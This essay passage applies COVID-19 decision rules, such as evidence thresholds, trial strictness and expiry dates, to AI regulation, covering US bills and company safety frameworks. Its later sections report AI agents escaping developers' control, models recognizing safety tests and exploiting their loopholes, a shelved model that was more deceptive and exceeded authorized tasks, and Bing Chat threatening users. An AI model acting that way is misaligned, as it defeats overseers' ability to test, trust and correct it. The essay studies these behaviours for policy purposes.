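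Berger and colleagues argued that even informal use of decision theory can make officials' choices more responsible and transparent. An official can take a weighted average of the models or favour those that predict the worst outcomes. If an official gives equal weight to the two estimates and to a third possibility, that an earlier start would have saved nobody, the average is 19,000 lives saved. The official could then explain which weight mattered and what would change the decision, which a minister who claims to be following the science cannot do.

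### How strict a trial should be

A regulator that waits for a trial can still choose how strong the result has to be. By convention, regulators accept at most a 5% risk of a false positive, and often less. In a 2020 article, Shomesh Chaudhuri, the MIT economist Andrew Lo and two colleagues calculated what limit would do the least harm in an epidemic. A stricter limit keeps out more ineffective drugs, but it also rejects more drugs that work and requires a larger trial, during which people continue to die.

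One study combined a model of a clinical trial with a model of an epidemic to find the trial size and false-positive limit that minimized the expected harm from false positives and false negatives. The best trial was smaller, and its false-positive limit looser, when the disease was more infectious and deadly.

| Assumed epidemic | Best limit for a drug | Best limit for a vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Each case infects two others throughout | 7.1% | 13.6% |
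| Each case infects three others at first, falling to 1.5 | 14.4% | 26.4% |

Both rows assume that 0.1% of the population is infected at the start. The limit for a vaccine is looser, probably because a vaccine can protect people who have not yet caught the disease, so delaying it does more harm.

These results support a compromise between the two sides of the COVID-19 dispute. Even in the faster epidemic, Chaudhuri and colleagues did not recommend skipping trials. A drug like hydroxychloroquine, whose recipients died slightly more often than other patients, would have failed under any of the four limits. But the best limits were up to about five times the usual 5%.

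A looser limit also makes trials faster, because they need fewer people. The trial in the worked example at the start needed nearly 11,000 people in each group. With a limit of 14.4%, counting only results that favour the measure, it would need about 5,000 in each.

If masks did nothing, chance would produce a benefit at least as large as the one in the ten pooled influenza trials of masks 12.7% of the time. That result fails the usual 5% limit and the 7.1% limit but passes the 14.4% limit. The limits apply to drugs and vaccines, and influenza is not COVID-19, so this does not prove that masks met the right standard. But masks have milder side effects than most drugs, which is a reason for an even looser limit. Officials who called the mask trials inconclusive were right by the usual convention, but that convention was not made for a disease whose cases double every few days.

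### The rules applied to masks, respirators and schools

The table below applies four rules to decisions from the earlier cases. The two numbers after each decision are the burden of acting during a test period and the harm from waiting. The numbers are invented, but most participants in the dispute would probably have ranked the burdens in the same order. The table assumes that the government can reverse each measure, so the threshold is *c*/*D*.

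| Decision | Require a trial first | Precautionary principle | Lowest expected harm | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth masks on buses and in shops, April 2020 (1, 10) | Wait | Act | Act if *p* is above 0.10 | Act |
| FFP3 respirators on COVID-19 wards, December 2020 (2, 10) | Wait | Act | Act if *p* is above 0.20 | Act |
| Closing schools for a month, March 2020 (4, 10) | Keep open | Either | Close if *p* is above 0.40 | Close |
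| Keeping primary schools shut into spring 2021 (8, 5) | Depends on who must prove their case | Either | Reopen whatever *p* is | Reopen |

Every rule except the one requiring a trial favours cloth masks, and the result hardly depends on the numbers used. In April 2020, SAGE thought masks probably had a small effect. Even if an official agreed and counted only a small effect in *D*, masks would still pass the threshold unless wearing one was a serious burden.

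The case for respirators is less clear. Public Health England's proposal of December 2020 fits the rule for reversible measures well, because officials would have reviewed it every week. But the assigned burden of 2 is open to dispute, given the injuries to staff and the work of fit testing. If the burden were 5, the threshold would be 0.50, and a sceptic who doubted that respirators helped on real wards could reasonably reject the proposal. Opening windows, however, is so small a burden that a small chance of airborne spread was enough to justify it.

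In March 2020, the case for closing schools depended on whether a modest cut in transmission would bring the epidemic under control, since SPI-M-O could not tell whether each case was already infecting fewer than one other person. Advisers who thought London's hospitals might be full within weeks could easily have put the probability of this above 0.40. By the spring of 2021, keeping schools shut did more harm because pupils had already lost months of learning, and reopening did less harm where infections were low and staff had protection. If staying shut does more harm than reopening could, no probability is high enough to justify it.

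Someone who disputes that conclusion probably disagrees about the size of the harm. A teacher with a sick partner might put it at 20, which would lower the threshold to 0.40. Better data on infection in schools could narrow the factual part of this disagreement, but no decision rule can settle how to weigh an older person's life against a child's education. The total also does not show that children bore most of the burden of closed schools while adults received most of the benefit.

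Brennan and colleagues argued that a government needs a stronger justification to coerce people than to leave them alone. A threshold that only adds up harms ignores this, but officials can account for it by giving extra weight to legally imposed burdens. If they triple the weight of these burdens, the threshold for requiring masks rises to 0.30, while the threshold for advising them stays at 0.10. Closing schools for a month would not be justified, because its burden would rise to 12 against a harm of 10. The weight is a political choice, which ministers should make openly instead of leaving to modellers.

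### Fixing the rule in advance

A reversible measure needs only a low chance of success to be justified, provided the government will reverse it if it fails. Martin and colleagues doubted that governments would withdraw mask rules that did not work. Suppose the measure imposes a burden of 2 during the test and 6 afterwards, the harm from waiting is 10, and there is an even chance that officials keep the measure after it fails. The required chance of success then rises from 0.20 to about 0.38. A measure with a 30% chance of working would therefore be justified only if the government could credibly promise to end it if it failed.

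One way to make the promise credible is to give each measure an expiry date when it begins. In November 2025 the Inquiry recommended time limits on emergency powers and regular reports on their use. An expiry date also shifts the burden of proof from people who want to wait at the start, when delay is most harmful, to people who want to continue the measure when the date arrives. White and colleagues made a similar comparison with holding a suspect for 24 hours before bringing charges.

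Officials should review a measure once its effects have had time to appear. Intensive care admissions follow infection by about three weeks, so a review after one week would capture little of a measure's effect on hospitals, and one after four or five weeks would capture much more. The harms of some measures take longer to appear. Nobody could have measured lost learning in the first month of school closures, so officials reviewing a closure need to estimate it from earlier interruptions to schooling, or they will count only the effects that appear quickly.

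Officials can settle most of the details before a crisis. A plan for masks, for example, might include these steps:

1. Recommend cloth masks in crowded indoor places when infections double in less than a week.
2. Introduce any legal requirement in districts chosen by lot, with the others following two weeks later.
3. End the requirement after eight weeks unless officials publish a new estimate of its benefit and burden.
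4. Replace cloth masks with surgical ones when hospitals have enough for a set number of weeks.

The numbers in this plan are only examples. If officials set the real ones early, people who disagree about masks may be able to agree on a procedure, because nobody yet knows which side the rule will help. Ethics committees and lawyers can object while there is still time to change the design, and Norway's researchers did not have that time. Officials will also know what data to collect, such as a current count of hospital equipment.

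A fixed plan can also be wrong. Britain had prepared mainly for influenza, and the next epidemic may spread in a way nobody has planned for. Officials need the power to depart from the plan, but they should have to publish their reasons when they do.

### When the numbers are guesses

One objection to this approach is that nobody knew *p* or *D* in the spring of 2020. Even with years of data, experts still disagree about the benefit of an earlier lockdown. A formula may make a guess look like a measurement, and officials can adjust the inputs until they get the answer they want.

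But a government that waits is also guessing about whether a measure works. If the threshold for recommending masks is a 0.10 chance that they work, a minister who declines to recommend them is acting as if the chance is lower. Few of the officials who hesitated over masks would have defended that estimate. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* reproduces the Inquiry's lesson that "putting off decisions until later is in itself a decision not to intervene."

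The rule also requires less precision than it seems to, because officials need to know only whether the probability that a measure helps is above or below the threshold. Suppose the cost of masks lies between 0.5 and 2 and the harm from waiting between 5 and 20. The threshold then lies between 0.025 and 0.40, and anyone who thinks masks are more likely than not to help should recommend them throughout that range. For a month of closed schools, a cost between 2 and 8 and the same range of harm give a threshold anywhere from 0.10 to above 1. Officials cannot decide from the formula alone in that case, but they can use it to identify which missing facts matter. They should fund research on those facts first, such as a survey of how often children are infected.

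The wide range of published estimates increases the danger of adjusted inputs. Officials can reduce this danger by publishing their ranges for cost, harm and probability before they decide, naming the people who supplied them, and, at each review, comparing the forecasts with what happened. Asking several independent teams for estimates is also sensible, but a government should not wait for the teams to agree. If one credible estimate in February 2020 implied hundreds of thousands of deaths and the others had not yet arrived, officials could have acted on a weighted average and revised it later.

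Some estimates will still be little better than guesses. When this is true of both a measure's benefit and its burden, and the burden is heavy, a short measure with a fixed end date is easier to justify than a long one or none, because a few weeks of data will be more useful than further argument about the guesses.

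## What carries over to uncertain risks from AI

In the spring of 2020, officials could count deaths from COVID-19, but they did not know how many deaths masks or school closures would prevent. Officials who write rules for advanced AI have to weigh harms, the worst of which have never happened. They too must decide how much evidence to require while the danger may be growing.

### The evidence dilemma

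The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, is the second edition of a scientific review that governments set up after a 2023 summit on AI safety. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems are becoming more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They make no policy recommendations and do not say which mistake is worse.

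The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", and that delay might make it impossible to reduce the risk at all if capabilities advanced suddenly. The 2026 edition uses the word "entrenching", which adds the concern that a bad rule will stay in place. Martin and colleagues had the same concern about mask mandates. The threshold formula is also stricter for measures that a government will not drop.

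The 2025 edition also mentioned two kinds of framework that might ease the dilemma. Some trigger preset safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, so a company can carry on until then. Others put the burden of proof on the developer, who must provide evidence of safety before releasing a model, so a lack of evidence holds back the release.

### Waiting for evidence, or regulating to get it

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science.

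Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the precautionary principle for AI, arguing that estimates of the chance of disaster are meaningless without past data to calibrate them. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani took a milder view and asked for a high evidentiary standard only where a policy was "highly committal".

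Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collected and answered these statements. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a very high standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is a skewed sample. Companies disclose what suits them. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still associate that group with worse things in ways that few tests detect.

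Unprecedented harms leave no evidence until they occur. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers discounted safety warnings partly because the first nine launches had succeeded. The tenth killed the crew. The example shows that a clean record does not prove safety, but it is a poor guide to how often warnings are right, because warnings that come to nothing tend to be forgotten.

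They also compare some calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". Five of the 17 researchers in Bommasani's group, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had company ties that their article did not list. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they do not refute its argument. The comparison with tobacco does not refute it either, because doctors in 1965 already had a great deal of evidence that smoking kills, and nobody has comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe.

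The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' paper is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. If a government requires developers to register any model that costs more than a set amount to train, the worst likely result is some unnecessary paperwork.

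They list 15 goals of this kind, including independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15. The United Kingdom and the United States had each met one, by setting up a government institute to study AI risks.

Developers may complain about the burden, but Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies had already promised to do much of this voluntarily. Voluntary promises are weaker than they look because lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later cite in court. Without a legal duty, some of the evidence will never exist. Developers may also object that the documents could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded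 people, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

The two camps have since moved closer. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025), Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for example through testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group that Newsom convened after the veto, addressed the evidence dilemma. California, New York and Illinois have now enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

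Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies mainly to heavier measures. A regulator who can say only that the chance of disaster lies somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in five can still justify requiring registration, because the burden is tiny, but cannot tell from that range whether to halt a company's research for a year. The lack of data is therefore a minor problem for process rules such as registration and a serious one for substantive rules such as a research halt, much as it mattered more for closing schools than for opening windows.

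### How far AI resembles the pandemic

| Feature | COVID-19 in 2020 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Infections doubled about every four days | Capabilities grow over months; the growth of harm is unknown |
| Light measures | Cloth masks, open windows | Registration, incident reports |
| Heavy measures | Stay-at-home orders, closed schools | Blocked releases, limits on capabilities |
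| Steps nobody can undo | Infections and deaths | Publishing a model's weights |
| Randomized trials | Fast for drugs, slow for masks | Possible for some kinds of misuse, not for a catastrophe |
| Who proposes the risky step | Often unclear | The developer |

The faster a risk grows, the more harm a delay can do. Bengio and colleagues report that, in about a year, AI agents went from reliably completing programming tasks that take a human under 10 minutes to ones that take about half an hour. At that rate the length of the tasks would increase by about 9% in four weeks, while unchecked infections in March 2020 would have increased 128-fold. Progress has been faster since, and by December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. That is still much slower than an epidemic, so a regulator has time for a study lasting some weeks, unlike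 ministers in March 2020.

Laws take longer to come into force than studies take to run. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft American bill that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Even if progress slowed to the earlier rate, AI agents would by then be completing tasks about five times as long.

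Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen applied complexity theory to this problem in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025). In complex systems, growth can be nonlinear and one failure can set off others, so responding late can lead to many times as much harm as responding early. Models of England's first lockdown support this for epidemics, as a week's delay may have doubled the deaths. The same conclusion holds for AI only if harm, and not just capability, grows in this way, which it might. In *Policy can still work on short timelines* (November 2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford described growing fears that AI would soon be able to train a more powerful successor without human help, which some people expected as early as the following summer. Each generation would then speed up the next, making AI much more like an epidemic than it has been so far.

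Delaying an AI model is also easier to reverse than publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that delays a model by a month can release it the month after, but it cannot get published weights back, because anyone may have copied them. White and colleagues used the same asymmetry to defend the first lockdowns. For AI, as for lockdowns, it justifies a short delay better than a long one. AI is already useful in healthcare, research and education, so the losses from a restriction would add up over years, as children's losses did when schools stayed shut into 2021.

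Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to plan a dangerous laboratory task with or without an AI model, which would measure the marginal risk that Casado asked about. A company could also release a model to customers in random order and compare how often accounts with and without it take part in fraud. But nobody can randomize a catastrophe that would affect everyone, and even large tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer who examines 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of seeing no harm. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. If each had one conversation a week with this model, about 7,000 conversations would be harmful every week.

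In one respect, the precautionary case is easier to make for AI than it was in the pandemic. The Wingspread statement put the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity, but it was unclear who the proponent was when a school closed or stayed open. A company that wants to release a model is clearly a proponent. It also knows more about the model than any regulator does and can test it more cheaply.

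### Where the comparison fails

When Ioannidis doubted the death rate in March 2020, Lipsitch could point to full hospitals in Italy and Wuhan. Planners also had records of SARS and several influenza pandemics. The worst AI risks have no such precedent. The closest events are a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California who has since introduced a bill on the subject, called them harbingers of the threat in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The incidents make loss of control a realistic danger and not merely an imaginable one, which was one of Gardiner's conditions for precaution. But they don't provide a death rate or a doubling time, so nobody can use them to calculate how much harm a year's delay would do.

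Without such numbers, the threshold formula gives little guidance. If the imagined loss is human extinction, the formula justifies almost any restriction, and Sunstein's objection applies again, because restrictions have worst cases of their own. They might delay medical treatments, or let developers who ignore the rules overtake those who follow them. A mask rule in England protected people there whatever France did, but a country that limits only its own AI developers remains exposed to models from everywhere else. A heavy restriction may therefore impose its full burden for little benefit unless other countries join in.

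The burdens also fall on different people. Stay-at-home orders fell on whole populations, which is why Brennan and colleagues wanted such strong proof. A rule about releasing the most advanced models falls first on a few wealthy companies. Their liberty matters, and their customers lose too, but the argument from coercion is weaker against such a rule than against confining people to their homes.

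A virus also does not behave better when someone is testing it.

### Whether waiting brings clearer evidence

Waiting makes sense only if it produces information that could change the decision. Mask trials were slow and mostly inconclusive, but participants had no reason to make masks look better than they were. Tests of AI models may be getting less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers may fail to detect a dangerous capability before release.

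A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better as a result. If it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, its behaviour in the test may still be a fair sample. To find out whether suspicion changes its behaviour, researchers would have to compare how it acts when it suspects a test with how it acts when it doesn't. If it nearly always suspects one, they would have few cases where it doesn't.

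A safety test is much less informative if a dangerous model can recognize it. Suppose an official thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a safe model always passes. If a dangerous model passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers that estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous model recognizes the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9%, and repeating the same test may barely lower it further.

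This weakens the case for waiting, since the extra months might bring only more passes of that kind. It also weakens the case for requiring such tests for a licence, because a regulator who approves models for passing a test the models can recognize puts the burden of proof on developers but makes it very easy to meet.

Other evidence does improve with time. Security analyses by AI companies already show criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks, and a year of incident reports would show much more about how often this happens and which defences work. When harm comes as many small incidents, it is reasonable to wait while collecting data, much as it was for mask policy after the first wave. When a harm may happen only once and be irreversible, the decisive evidence could be the disaster itself. The evidentiary standard therefore has to depend on the kind of risk, because a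 single standard for all AI risk would be too strict for one kind or too lax for the other.

### Who must prove what in the American bills

On 3 December 2026 Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing one, and they could not release a model if the evidence was missing. Independent organizations would do the testing under a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

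Something close to this already happens informally. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a few trusted partners at the government's request, until the Trump administration cleared a broad release in July 2026. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect make this practice official. With a published procedure, a company would at least know what it had to show.

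The bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, takes the other approach. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. If the evidence is missing, the model can be released. Critics of the droplet theory faced a similar default.

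The word "imminent" causes most of the difficulty. Justice Krever, whom the SARS Commission quoted with approval, also wrote of an impending threat, but accepted reasonable evidence of one. Hospital beds fill about three weeks after people are infected, so a health minister who had to prove in court that hospitals were about to overflow would always act too late. The test also requires the harm to reach a minimum size, but doesn't lower the proof required as the harm grows beyond it. Suppose, with invented figures, that holding back an AI model for three months costs $100 million. A government minimizing expected losses should hold it back if the chance of a $1 billion disaster is above one in ten, or if the chance of a $100 billion disaster is above one in 1,000. A court that demands an imminent risk in both cases will demand far too much proof in the second.

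Under the draft, the court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that it would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft has a better argument behind it than its critics allow. Hashim reads it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted and that now wants protection. Officials who can withhold approval can use that power to punish a firm they dislike, and courts are the usual defence against that. This is a real drawback of licensing, but a court could guard against it without requiring proof of imminent catastrophe. A law could let the government halt a release for a few weeks on reasonable grounds, then require it to justify any extension before a judge, who would weigh the harm of wrongly blocking the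 release against the harm of wrongly allowing it. White and colleagues compare a first lockdown to holding a suspect before charge, which has the same structure.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company would rewrite part of the text. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. The company's promise to change who may regulate was therefore clearer than its promise to change how much the government must prove.

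By 4 December Congress was considering three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would require models to meet government standards before release and let the government limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. The power to limit growth is the closest thing in American law-making to a lockdown, and it needs correspondingly better evidence or a short time limit. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

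### Thresholds that companies set in advance

In 2025, 12 AI companies published or updated safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage risks as their models improve. The frameworks rely mainly on if-then commitments, in which a company agrees to add specified safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that the model has reached a specified level of danger. Like the mask plan with an expiry date, these commitments let people agree on a response before they know whose product it will affect.

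In 2025, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would help. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later recommended the same precautionary rule for routes of infection.

In September 2026 OpenAI went further and shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI did not wait for evidence that these faults had hurt anyone. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for a replacement. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its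 tests despite any ability it had to recognize them, which is some evidence that such tests still catch problems.

But the company in this example writes the standard, runs the tests and judges the result. It could loosen the standard under pressure from a rival, and outsiders might never learn of this or of models that passed when they should have failed. Britain's hospital rules had a similar weakness, since the committee that wrote them also decided when the evidence was good enough to change them. A company can reduce the problem by publishing each threshold and the tests behind it before training ends, naming who may waive it, and giving outside evaluators the results even when the model passes.
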